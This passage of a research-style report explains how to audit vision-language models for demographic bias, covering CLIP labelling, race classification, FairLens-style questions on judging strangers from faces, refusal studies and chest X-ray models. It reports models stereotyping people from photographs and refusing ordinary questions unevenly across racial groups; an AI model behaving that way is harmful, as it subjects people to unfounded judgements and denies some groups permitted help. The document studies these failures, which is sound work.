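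The parallel is closest when there are only two captions, such as "man" and "woman", because an auditor can move the dividing line between them. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested the effect of moving the line on photographs cropped to the area around the eyes. Using its raw scores, CLIP correctly classified 97.7 percent of men and 49.8 percent of women. After an adjustment that the study calls alignment, the figures were 81.6 and 77.8 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 72.4 to 79.7 percent. Most of the original gap therefore came from the position of the line rather than from CLIP's ability to separate women from men.

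Adding a caption to the list is only partly like raising a face matcher's threshold. It can only take photographs away from the existing labels, much as a higher threshold can only remove matches. But a higher threshold applies equally to every pair, whereas adding "child" made CLIP less likely to give children the other labels and hardly affected adults. The same list can therefore be stricter for some groups than for others, so NIST's rule of one threshold for everyone has no exact counterpart here.

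An auditor also can't cover the range of possible caption lists. Testing five thresholds gave a good picture of the UK police software because thresholds run along a single scale from lenient to strict, but caption lists have no such order. The practical substitute is to audit the list that the operator will use, then repeat the audit with captions added, removed and reworded to see how much the gaps change.

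### Label gaps and error gaps

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of women, 300 of them nurses, and 1,000 photographs of men, 50 of them nurses. A perfect classifier labels 30 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men "nurse", a gap of 25 percentage points. A classifier that labels 175 women and 175 men "nurse" has no gap, but it misses at least 125 of the female nurses and wrongly labels at least 125 of the men.

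The share of a group that gets a label depends on three things:

$$\text{share labelled}=\pi\times\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here π is the share of the group that belongs in the category. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people who get the label, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else who gets it. An auditor who knows only what share of the group got the label can't work out either rate. Face matching avoids this problem because the auditor always knows whether a pair of images shows the same person.

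CLIP labeled men in the Congress photographs "doctor" more often than women, but some members of Congress are doctors, so part of that gap could be accurate. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar case, in which a model predicted "hijab" far more often for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people in UTKFace. The photographs weren't labeled for who was wearing a hijab, so nobody could tell whether the model was biased.

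Gustafson and colleagues at Meta built the FACET test set to supply the missing labels. It covers 50,000 people in 32,000 images. Trained annotators put each person in one of 52 categories, mostly occupations, sports and hobbies, and recorded headscarves, perceived gender, age group and skin tone. The annotators did not record race, partly because the researchers do not consider it visually salient and partly because wrong labels can cause distress. Researchers therefore can't use FACET to find a racial gap in how well a model recognises occupations.

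### Audits of occupations

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used FACET to compare true positive rates for men and women in each category. For a large version of CLIP, the average gap was 8.9 percentage points and the gap in the worst category was 49.8. These gaps measure differences in how often CLIP fails to label, say, guitarists as guitarists, but not in how often it wrongly labels other people as guitarists.

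Some FACET audits leave it unclear whether they measured errors. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, describe their measure as a gender gap in recall (the true positive rate), but their formula compares how often men and women get each label, regardless of their true category. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, give the same formula and report average gaps of 11.1 to 11.7 percentage points for three unmodified models.

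The formula can't produce gaps that large. Each group's shares add up to 100 percent, so the differences across all the labels add up to at most 200 percentage points, and the average over 52 categories has a ceiling:

$$\frac{1}{52}\sum_{k=1}^{52}\left|P(\text{label }k\mid\text{women})-P(\text{label }k\mid\text{men})\right|\le\frac{2}{52}\approx 3.8\%$$

Zhao and colleagues therefore probably calculated gaps in recall but printed the wrong formula. Readers who relied on that formula would think the study had measured how often each sex gets each label, regardless of whether the label is correct.

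*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. The researchers tested a version of CLIP trained on public web data. They reduced FACET to 42 categories by removing ten that they describe as prediction sinks, such as "patient" and "student". In 19 of the 42 categories, CLIP gave men and women in the same occupation significantly different labels. The table gives the results for the label "nurse".

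| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrongly labelled "nurse" | 39.4% | 78.2% |
| Nurses not labelled "nurse" | 55.1% | 16.9% |

CLIP wrongly labels women as nurses more often than it does men, and it misses female nurses less often than male ones. Group B in the worked example of a face matcher has much the same pattern. An auditor who measured only missed nurses would conclude that CLIP works better for women.

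The label also gives very little information about a person's job. CLIP called 78 percent of female doctors and 83 percent of female nurses "nurse", compared with 39 percent of male doctors and 45 percent of male nurses. Being a nurse instead of a doctor raised the chance of the label by about 5 percentage points for either sex, while being a woman instead of a man raised it by nearly 40.

These figures depend on FACET's labels, and annotators often can't tell from a photograph whether someone is a doctor. Gustafson and colleagues give the example of a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse, and they let annotators add a second category in such cases. If annotators tended to label women as nurses and men as doctors, the labels would contain the same stereotype as CLIP's predictions, and the audit would understate CLIP's errors.

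### Looking for the source inside CLIP

Yasser and colleagues also tried to find which parts of CLIP produce the gender gap. The image encoder they studied has 384 attention heads, components that each add to the final image vector. The researchers compared the heads' outputs with CLIP's vectors for words such as "woman" and "doctor" and picked out four heads that seemed to carry information about gender. They then replaced each of these four heads' outputs with its average over all the photographs, which removes what the head contributes about the particular person.

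The share of female doctors labelled "doctor" rose from 13.4 to 29.6 percent, and the share labelled "nurse" fell from 78.2 to 55.3 percent. Results for male doctors hardly changed. A single head in the last layer accounted for most of the effect. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, so part of the gain came from shifting the balance between the two labels.

The researchers chose the settings for picking heads by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one that most reduced their bias measure without lowering accuracy. With that many combinations, the best result could be due to chance. To check, they removed four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. The bias measure fell by 0.019 when they removed the chosen heads. When they removed random ones, it stayed the same on average, with a typical variation of 0.002. The search would be unlikely to produce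 a difference that large by luck.

The bias measure is less convincing. It runs from 0, for no link between gender and predicted occupation, to 1, and it fell from 0.381 to 0.362. It can't be an average over the 19 occupations with significant gaps, because only four of them scored above 0.255, so their average could be no higher than 0.28. It probably pools all the photographs, which would mix errors with real differences in who does which job. Even a perfect classifier would link women with nursing if most of the nurses in the photographs were women. The results for doctors are better evidence because they compare men and women in the same occupation.

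The same method failed for age. CLIP recognised 89.3 percent of young guards and 44.8 percent of older ones, though there were only 29 older guards. Removing three heads that seemed to carry age information did not narrow the gap.

Zhao and colleagues found gender information spread widely across the final image vectors of a smaller CLIP model. Overwriting the 100 of 512 numbers most closely tied to gender barely reduced how well a simple classifier could predict gender from the rest, from 94.7 to 94.0 percent. Removing five directions, each a weighted combination of all the numbers, reduced it to 67.7 percent. This is compatible with a few attention heads mattering most, because one head can affect every number in the vector. When the researchers removed five directions before sorting FACET photographs, the average gender gap fell only from 11.6 to 9.9 percentage points.

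Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for the source in the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, they used AI models to label the perceived gender and race of people in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. Counts of how often each gender appeared with particular terms predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in models trained on the data. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, also appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. In OpenAI's audit, by contrast, CLIP put white and Indian faces in the crime categories most often. The difference may be due to OpenAI's different training data or to the racial captions that competed with "criminal" in its test.

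### When race is the answer

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, September 2026) reports FairFace results for nine multimodal language models. Six are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill in its words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each model had to choose a person's race from FairFace's seven categories. The table gives the share of each group that four of the models labelled correctly on tightly cropped faces. The last two columns are for diffusion models.

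| Group | InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | LaViDa-Dream | LaViDa-LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 92.6% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 68.3% |
| East Asian | 90.9% | 88.7% | 97.5% | 76.8% |
| Indian | 52.5% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 64.1% |
| Latino | 50.0% | 21.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 45.1% | 48.9% | 16.9% | 8.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 19.4% | 35.6% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| White | 82.0% | 86.6% | 55.6% | 64.4% |

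The table differs from an ordinary demographic audit because race is both the label being predicted and the variable used to group the results. A model that always answered "East Asian" would score 100 percent for East Asian people and zero for everyone else. LaViDa-Dream comes close to this. It labeled 98 percent of East Asian faces "East Asian", but also 84 percent of Southeast Asian, 63 percent of Latino and 34 percent of white faces. Across all the groups, which were the same size, only about a quarter of its "East Asian" answers were correct, so its high score for East Asian people mostly reflects how often it uses the label.

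Each group can also suffer only one kind of error. A white person can be wrongly labelled as not white, but only people in other groups can be wrongly labelled white. An auditor therefore can't give two error rates for each group, as NIST does for face matchers, and a gain for one group may be a loss for another. One comparison in OpenAI's 2021 tests treated everyone who was not white as a single group. When CLIP matched faces to captions, it correctly labelled 58.3 percent of white faces and 91.3 percent of the others. A simple classifier trained on labelled faces, using CLIP's image features, scored 93.4 and 92.8 percent. The features therefore contained enough information to classify both groups almost equally well, and the gap came from the boundary that the captions set between the categories.

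The amount of background in the picture can also move that line. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas used a looser crop, the older model LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 24 to 52 percent for Latino faces but fell from 80 to 62 percent for white faces. The crop also affects gender answers. The diffusion model MMaDA correctly identified 68.5 percent of women and 91.9 percent of men with the tight crop, and about 94 percent of both with the looser one.

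Label errors distort results more here than in face matching. In face matching, a false match involving someone with the wrong race label still counts as a false match, but for the wrong group. In race classification, a wrong label can also make a correct answer count as an error. FairFace's labels are annotators' judgements, so Atabuzzaman and Thomas describe accuracy as agreement with perceived race. People often disagree in these judgements. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the race of 648 people in web images, the two agreed with a kappa of 0.65, and their agreement with the researchers' classifier was 0.64. However, ambiguous faces can't explain all of the errors in the table. LaViDa-Dream called most Latino people East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA most often called them Indian or white, even though the two models share the same image encoder and training process.

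An auditor can avoid the circularity by grouping people by an attribute other than the one the model is predicting, for example by comparing how often it misclassifies race for men and for women. To find out how a model treats each racial group, the auditor should publish the full table of which labels each group received, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show which wrong labels the model assigned.

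## Assistants asked to judge or identify a person from one photograph

When someone shows a chat assistant a stranger's face and asks whether the person is dangerous, the assistant should say that the photograph can't show this. Because there is no true answer to check against, an auditor can't calculate the two error rates used in face recognition audits. But the auditor can still measure how often a model judges people anyway, and whether it treats some groups differently.

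### Why error rates fail here

Measuring FMR and FNMR requires photographs with a known answer. To measure them for judgments of danger, an auditor would need one set of photographs of dangerous people and another of harmless people. Even then, the faces would give the model no evidence of which set a person came from.

A model can also lower its error rate by stereotyping. Suppose a collection has the faces of 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 doctors, 50 of them women. A model that labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor is right 140 times out of 200. A model that always answers that it can't tell is never right, so it looks far worse. Reporting results for female doctors separately would reveal the problem, as it did for CLIP. But the audit would still count more accurate guesses as an improvement, even though the model shouldn't guess people's jobs from their faces at all.

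OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) uses the term "ungrounded inference" for a conclusion that neither the image nor the text justifies. A model should not give a definite answer to a question that invites such an inference, whoever is in the photograph. Any definite answer is a fault, and giving one group more of these answers, or harsher ones, is a further fault. An auditor can measure both faults knowing only the group labels of the people pictured.

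### The FairLens benchmark

In September 2026, Khazaie and colleagues published results for eight multimodal language models on questions of this kind. They used 1,505 real faces of adults aged 25 to 65 from UTKFace, along with the dataset's coarse race labels. Each model answered 38 multiple-choice and 31 free-text questions about every face, covering hiring, law and health care.

No one can tell from a face the answer to 21 of the multiple-choice questions, such as whether the person looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. The correct option for these is "Cannot tell". The other 17 have a definite answer, usually because the evidence is in the question. In one, the model reads that a candidate has enough experience and qualifications for a role and must say whether to invite them to an interview. It should answer yes, whatever the candidate looks like.

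Soundness is the share of multiple-choice answers that match the correct option. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives an adverse answer, such as "suspect", "sick" or "no" to an interview. Demographic association compares how often the model assigns each group an unsupported role or status instead of answering "Cannot tell". If $r_g$ is the adverse answer rate for group *g* and $a_g$ is its association rate, the two gaps are:

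$$\text{parity gap}=\max_g r_g-\min_g r_g\qquad\text{association gap}=\max_g a_g-\min_g a_g$$

The table gives averages across hiring, law and health care. The last column is the share of free-text answers that another AI model flagged as biased.

| Model | Soundness | Parity gap (points) | Association rate | Association gap (points) | Free text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 | 5.4% | 7.1 | 12.2% |
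| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 0.3 | 7.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 2.0 | 13.1% | 11.7 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 1.2 | 31.9% | 8.1 | 11.2% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 2.1 | 30.6% | 2.7 | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 4.0 | 82.2% | 9.3 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 | 99.0% | 0.7 | 14.6% |

Llama 3.2 Vision almost never chose "cannot tell." Its soundness was 7.0 percent on the legal questions and 4.4 percent on the health questions. "Cannot tell" is the correct option for eight of the nine legal questions, so a program that always chose it would score 89 percent. All eight models scored lower than that, including the best, GPT-5.2, at 86.4 percent.

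The soundness score penalizes both judging without evidence and ignoring evidence given in the question. GPT-5.2 seldom assigned unsupported roles, yet its soundness in hiring was only 67.4 percent, so most of its errors were probably on questions with a stated answer. Many of those offer only "yes" and "no", and Khazaie and colleagues count a reply that fits neither option as wrong. GPT-5.2 may have rejected qualified candidates or refused to assess anyone from a photograph. An employer would need to know which, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

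### What the group gaps miss

The association gap depends on whether a model gave a definite answer, but not on which one. A model that called every woman a nurse and every man a doctor would have an association rate of 100 percent for both sexes and a gap of zero. Khazaie and colleagues describe Llama's gap of 0.7 points as similar treatment across groups, but a gap that small shows only that the model judged every group about equally often. The parity gap doesn't detect this kind of stereotyping either, because the doctor-or-nurse questions have no adverse option. As with race classification, an auditor needs to publish how often each group received each label.

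The parity gap is a difference between two rates, so it can look small when both rates are low, even if one is several times the other. In hiring, Qwen2.5-VL gave adverse answers about 3.5 percent of the time for men and 0.8 percent for women, a gap of less than 3 points but a ratio of more than four. In health care, Llama's rates were 58.0 percent for men and 46.2 percent for women, a larger gap but a ratio of only 1.3.

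The most striking ratio in the study is based on very little data. InternVL3 gave adverse answers to 0.9 percent of health questions about Black people and 0.1 percent of those about Asian people, a ninefold difference. The test has 171 Asian faces and six health questions with an adverse option, which gives 1,026 answers. The 0.1 percent is therefore a single adverse answer, and one more would have halved the ratio. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge the lack of confidence intervals as a limitation.

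### Changing only the person's face

Photographs of two groups usually differ in more than race or sex. The people may wear different clothes or stand in different places, and a model may respond to those differences instead. A researcher testing a text model can change "woman" to "man" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. According to *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), changing only one attribute in an image is much harder, and the background can affect a model's prediction more than the person's gender does.

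One solution is to generate matched pictures from captions that differ only in the person's race and sex. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) used an image generator that keeps the rest of the scene similar, made more pictures than it needed and kept the best. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) reports a human check of 1,200 generated pictures, in which 90.8 percent showed the intended occupation, sex and race. The person's sex was unclear in 5.2 percent. But the entire scene is artificial, and a filter that favours clear examples may remove people who look less typical of their group.

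Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image editor to give each person ten faces, one for each combination of five races and two sexes. They kept the clothes, pose and background the same, so the background can't be the reason if a model recommends a lower salary for one version.

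The researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, was better educated or seemed safer to approach. Models usually picked men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. In the income comparisons, Black women often lost to nearly every other group, while white men often won. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for pairs of groups were on average 43 percentage points from an even split, out of a possible 50.

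That figure exaggerates the size of the bias. The models had to pick one of the two people and had no option to say they couldn't tell, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison. Salary recommendations give a better idea of the bias's size. Chen and colleagues made 24,000 requests by combining the edited portraits with short biographies, which were the same for every group. The recommended salaries still differed by race and sex. The differences were largest for chief executives, and for some other occupations the racial gaps shrank or reversed.

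They also compared Gemini's salary guesses on the edited pictures with its guesses on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs. They scored how far each group's answers differed from the overall pattern. For Black people the score was 19.4 on the ordinary photographs and 3.9 on the edited ones, and for Middle Eastern people it was 25.8 and 2.1. For education guesses, however, the score for Black people was higher on the edited pictures (4.9) than on the ordinary ones (2.5). Clothing and background can therefore hide a gap as well as enlarge one, although the two sets also show different people.

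### What the editing adds

An image editor told to change only race may also change a person's expression, apparent age or hair. Chen and colleagues found that 97.9 percent of their pictures showed the intended race and sex, and that using another editor led to broadly similar results on the multiple-choice questions. They still describe their findings as specific to this kind of editing, not as a pure measure of the effect of race or sex.

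More seriously, the editor may add its own stereotypes. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make 1,002 AI-generated faces look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and gay or straight. They then trained classifiers, which distinguished "gay" from "straight" versions 83 to 88 percent of the time but did no better than chance at telling apart two sets made with the same instruction. The instructions had ruled out flags and symbols, so the image models must have added other visual cues.

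The classifiers separated Hispanic from white versions with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping, because an edit to someone's apparent race should be visible. But the result for sexual orientation shows that image models add a made-up "look" for a group when prompted to depict it. If an audit uses such pictures, the audited model may be responding to a stereotype added by the image model instead of the person's apparent race. Auditors can reduce this risk by using image models from several companies and by having people compare the versions for unintended changes.

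### When a refusal is the right answer

Models often refuse to judge or identify a person from a photograph. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2 percent of their two-person comparisons, mostly because of refusals. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoided refusals by presenting the photograph as information about the user and asking for something unrelated, such as a story. None of the models it tested, including GPT-5, refused. An auditor can then compare, for example, the jobs a model gives its characters when the user appears to be a man or a woman.

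Such indirect tests matter because a model that refuses a direct question may still apply the stereotype. The models that Datta and colleagues tested consistently refused to say whether a person in a photograph was gay. But when asked to edit a photograph to make someone look gay or straight, Google's model refused only about 0.1 percent of requests, and OpenAI's refused 17 to 30 percent, depending on the collection of faces. When the researchers asked for character sketches based on the edited faces, the sketches differed systematically with the identity requested in the edit.

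The earlier rules for counting missing answers don't fit here, because a refusal can be the correct answer. An auditor should separately count answers to questions that can't be answered from the photograph and refusals of questions that can. These are the nearest equivalents of false matches and false non-matches, respectively. A model that refuses every question makes no errors of the first kind, but it fails on every question that could be answered from the photograph.

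In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) measured refusals for five racial groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent of requests about pictures of Asian people and 35.4 percent for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 percent for Asian people and 49.1 percent for Middle Eastern people. The other four models almost never refused. The gaps appeared both in questions about visible details and in questions that invited guesses about character.

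Qwen2-VL more often refuses to say what somebody is wearing when the picture shows an Asian person, which gives worse service for those pictures. It also answers questions about a person's character more often when the person is Black, which exposes Black people to more unfounded judgements. A single refusal rate would combine both kinds of question and not separate these two problems.

Refusals also vary in newer commercial models. *Hearsay* (2026) asked medical questions that referred to an image but did not include one, and changed only the description of the patient. For GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, the refusal rate depended on the patient's described demographics in at least one type of question. The link was strongest for Claude on skin conditions.

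### What developers publish about refusals

OpenAI trained GPT-4V in 2023 to refuse requests to identify people in photographs, state sensitive traits such as their race, or make ungrounded inferences about them. Identification requests included asking whether two photographs showed the same person. In internal tests, GPT-4V refused more than 98 percent of identification requests and 100 percent of requests for ungrounded inferences.

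The card shows how accurately the model recognised race, sex and age across demographic groups, and describes the results as similar. It doesn't break down refusals by group. OpenAI also warned that a system can harm some groups more than others even when it is equally accurate for all of them, depending on how people use it, and gave this as a reason for refusing most requests about sensitive traits.

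Refusals also deny blind and low-vision people information that sighted people get by looking. GPT-4V powered a service that describes photographs to these users, and many of its testers wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI was therefore working on ways to let the service describe faces without naming anyone.

In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported results for ordinary requests and for adversarial ones, which try to get around the refusal. The table gives the share of requests that each model correctly refused.

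| Request | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a person, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify a person, adversarial | 95% | 88% | 77% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 92% | 81% | 82% |

These figures have no group breakdown either. The o4-mini model failed to refuse 19 percent of adversarial requests for ungrounded inferences overall, but the rate could be much higher for some groups than for others.

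OpenAI's later cards give less information on this point. The vision tests in its GPT-5.1 card and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether the model responds safely to prohibited requests that combine text and images, in categories such as self-harm and hate. These tests include no separate figure for identifying people or inferring their traits.

Identification differs from trait inference because a name can be right or wrong. Naming someone may violate their privacy if the name is correct, or lead to a false accusation if it is wrong. An auditor should count correct names, wrong names and refusals separately for each group, since a model could expose the identities of people in one group more often while misidentifying people in another.

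### Audit habits that still work

Auditors should use the same question and answer options for every group, since both affect how readily a model judges people. The order of the pictures can also affect the answer. OpenAI's testers found that when they asked GPT-4V which US state to move to, it favoured the state whose flag came first. Chen and colleagues therefore showed the model each pair in both orders and kept the result only if it chose the same person both times.

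Auditors also still need enough different people in each group. Liao and colleagues collected 1,000 replies per group from each model, but used only ten pictures per group. If replies about the same picture had a correlation of 0.2, the earlier formula for repeated attempts would give:

$$\frac{10\times100}{1+99\times0.2}\approx48$$

With about 48 independent replies per group, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, more than the 15 points found for Qwen2-VL. The refusal gap persisted in a repeat test with real photographs from FairFace, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but that test also used only ten pictures per group. Asking more questions about the same ten pictures would hardly help, because at that correlation the replies could never be equivalent to more than 50 independent ones.

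### Using another model as the judge

Multiple-choice questions can't capture all stereotyping. A model might recommend two equally qualified candidates but praise one for warmth and the other for authority. Finding such differences requires reading free-text answers. Khazaie and colleagues gave each model in their study 46,655 free-text questions, then used another AI model to extract the opinions from each answer and flag those it classified as biased.

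In hiring, the share of answers flagged averaged 18.6 percent for men and 15.1 percent for women. It was 18.4 percent for white people, the highest of any racial group, and 15.4 percent for Black people, the lowest. It was 21.5 percent for people aged 60 or over and 15.8 percent for those under 30. These figures don't show who was worse off, because a judge could flag an answer for favouring someone as well as for disparaging them.

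Some of the questions also make the flags hard to interpret. One question is what concerns a security officer might incorrectly have about the person. An answer that mentions racial prejudice may be a warning about bias, but a judge could flag it as biased.

Critics of this method object that the judge has its own biases. Suppose 10 percent of the answers about each of two groups are biased. The judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the unbiased answers about each group, but catches 90 percent of the biased answers about group A and only 70 percent of those about group B. It then flags 13.5 percent of all answers about group A and 11.5 percent of those about group B. This 2-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and it is only slightly smaller than the 3-point racial differences in hiring.

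Two comparisons with human ratings offer some reassurance about using models as judges, but neither shows whether a judge is equally accurate on answers about different racial groups. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human raters 91.5 percent of the time on whether replies about companies such as Boeing and Starbucks were negative. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes in conversations were consistent with human ratings.

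An auditor can test the judge for bias by comparing its error rates across groups, although the same method fails on the original questions. If people rate a sample of answers about each group, the auditor can use their ratings to calculate the judge's false positives and false negatives for each group. Human raters have biases too, so several people should rate each answer, and the auditor should publish how often they disagree.

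## Vision-language models reading medical images

An auditor can use most of the face recognition method on a chest X-ray model. The model gives each image a score, a threshold turns the score into a yes or no, and a diagnosis shows whether the answer was right. But the auditor can't choose how many patients in each group are ill, and when an illness is more common in one group than another, some fairness goals can't be met together.

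### A chest X-ray model compared with radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on chest X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports. Medical researchers call such multimodal models vision-language models. CheXzero learned from the reports rather than from a list of diagnoses. To check an X-ray for pneumonia, a user compares it with the captions "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and applies a threshold to the resulting score.

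The audit covered almost 859,000 X-rays from five public collections: MIMIC, CheXpert and NIH from the United States, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. Only MIMIC and CheXpert record race. The researchers used the same threshold for every group, as NIST does for face matchers, and compared how often the model missed a diagnosis in each.

CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more accurate, on the 666 CheXpert images they had read. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores an X-ray with a finding higher than one without it, was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings. But its missed-diagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rates did, and the difference was especially large between Black women and white men.

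The size of those gaps is much less certain than the published statistics suggest. Black patients account for about 5 percent of CheXpert's images, so a test set with the same mix would include about 36 images of them, and only some would show any given finding. Yet Yang and colleagues report *p* values as small as 10<sup>−206</sup>. They also report a gap of 24.1 percentage points between women and men, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0, for a finding with 102 images in PadChest. With about 50 images of each sex, chance could move that gap by more than 10 points either way. The small *p* values and the narrow interval would both arise if the researchers had treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as 1,000 separate observations.

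The direction of the gaps is better supported, because they also appeared in MIMIC, which has 55,611 images of Black patients. CheXzero misclassified ill patients as healthy more often when they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still for combinations such as Black women. Among women, this error rate was about 20 points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. In PadChest, the gap between men and women was more than 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was more than 20 points for 45 of them.

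Yang and colleagues then tested how much CheXzero's features reveal about a patient. They trained a simple classifier on the features of 480 X-rays, balanced by sex, age and race. It identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three radiologists who looked at the same X-rays did little better than chance at identifying race. The researchers suggest that the demographic information in these features might cause the missed diagnoses.

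Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a network's features can contain information that its final step ignores. Finding race in the features with a classifier therefore doesn't show that the model uses it, although a classifier's inability to find race there would rule that out.

The diagnosis labels are also less certain than the identity labels in face matching. For MIMIC and NIH, software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If radiologists missed a disease more often in one group, the labels would include those errors, and an audit would count the model as correct whenever it made the same errors.

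### Missed diagnoses and false alarms

As in face matching, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Glocker and colleagues measured both errors at a single threshold for an ordinary image classifier. The table gives their results on MIMIC for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays that show an effusion | 27% | 28% | 17% |
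| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Effusions missed | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| False alarms among the other X-rays | 22% | 20% | 15% |

The model ranked X-rays at least as well for Black patients as for white patients. However, it missed more of the Black patients' effusions and gave them fewer false alarms, so reporting either error rate alone would be misleading. Yang and colleagues found a similar inverse relationship between the two error rates across groups in MIMIC.

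Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models, some of them built on the image encoders of CLIP and similar models. None had a statistically significant racial gap in AUROC within either of two hospitals, but 107 had a significant racial gap in false alarms at one hospital and 54 did at the other. The median gap between the racial groups with the most and fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The group with the fewest false alarms tended to have the most missed diagnoses.

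These results don't prove that the models rank every group's X-rays equally well. In the first hospital, a typical model's AUROC gap had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, and the median gap was 0.060. But the contrast with false alarms is strong, and it persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on racially balanced data or used an encoder with random weights. When they combined patients from all the hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, but some racial groups came mostly from one hospital, so differences between hospitals could explain these gaps.

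Hospitals accept far more false alarms than operators of face matchers do. NIST set its 2019 thresholds for 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons, while Glocker and colleagues set theirs for 20 false alarms in 100. A false alarm on an X-ray usually leads to another look or test, but a missed disease can go untreated. Both errors harm the patient in the image, whereas a false match in a police search harms someone other than the person in the image.

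A threshold therefore implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Suppose that treating an ill patient brings a benefit *B* and treating a healthy one does harm *C*. Treating somebody whose chance of being ill is *p* is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so the best threshold *t* satisfies:

$$\frac{C}{B}=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) uses this ratio to weigh false alarms against correct detections in each group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of screening everyone whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5 percent. At that threshold, one needless screening counts as about 1/66 as bad as one missed case.

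Yang and colleagues chose their threshold differently, by maximising Youden's *J*, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This gives the missed diagnosis rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, but the researchers say that missed diagnoses are the more serious error in screening. A hospital that agreed would use a lower threshold, which could change the size of the gaps.

### When one group is ill more often

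A doctor needs to know what share of flagged patients are ill. This is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on how common the illness is. Nobody uses a face recognition test to work out the equivalent, the share of declared matches that are correct, because it would depend on how many genuine and impostor pairs the tester chose for each group. Neither of the test's error rates depends directly on that mix.

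Suppose a model is tested on two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 30 percent of the patients are ill, and in group B, 10 percent are. In both groups, the model detects 80 percent of the ill patients and raises false alarms for 10 percent of the healthy ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 | 90 |
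| PPV | 77% | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged patient in group A is probably ill, while a flagged patient in group B is slightly more likely to be healthy than ill. If doctors order an invasive test for every flagged patient, more than half of those tested in group B won't need it.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects these quantities. If *p* is the share of a group that is ill, FPR is the false alarm rate and FNR is the missed-diagnosis rate, then:

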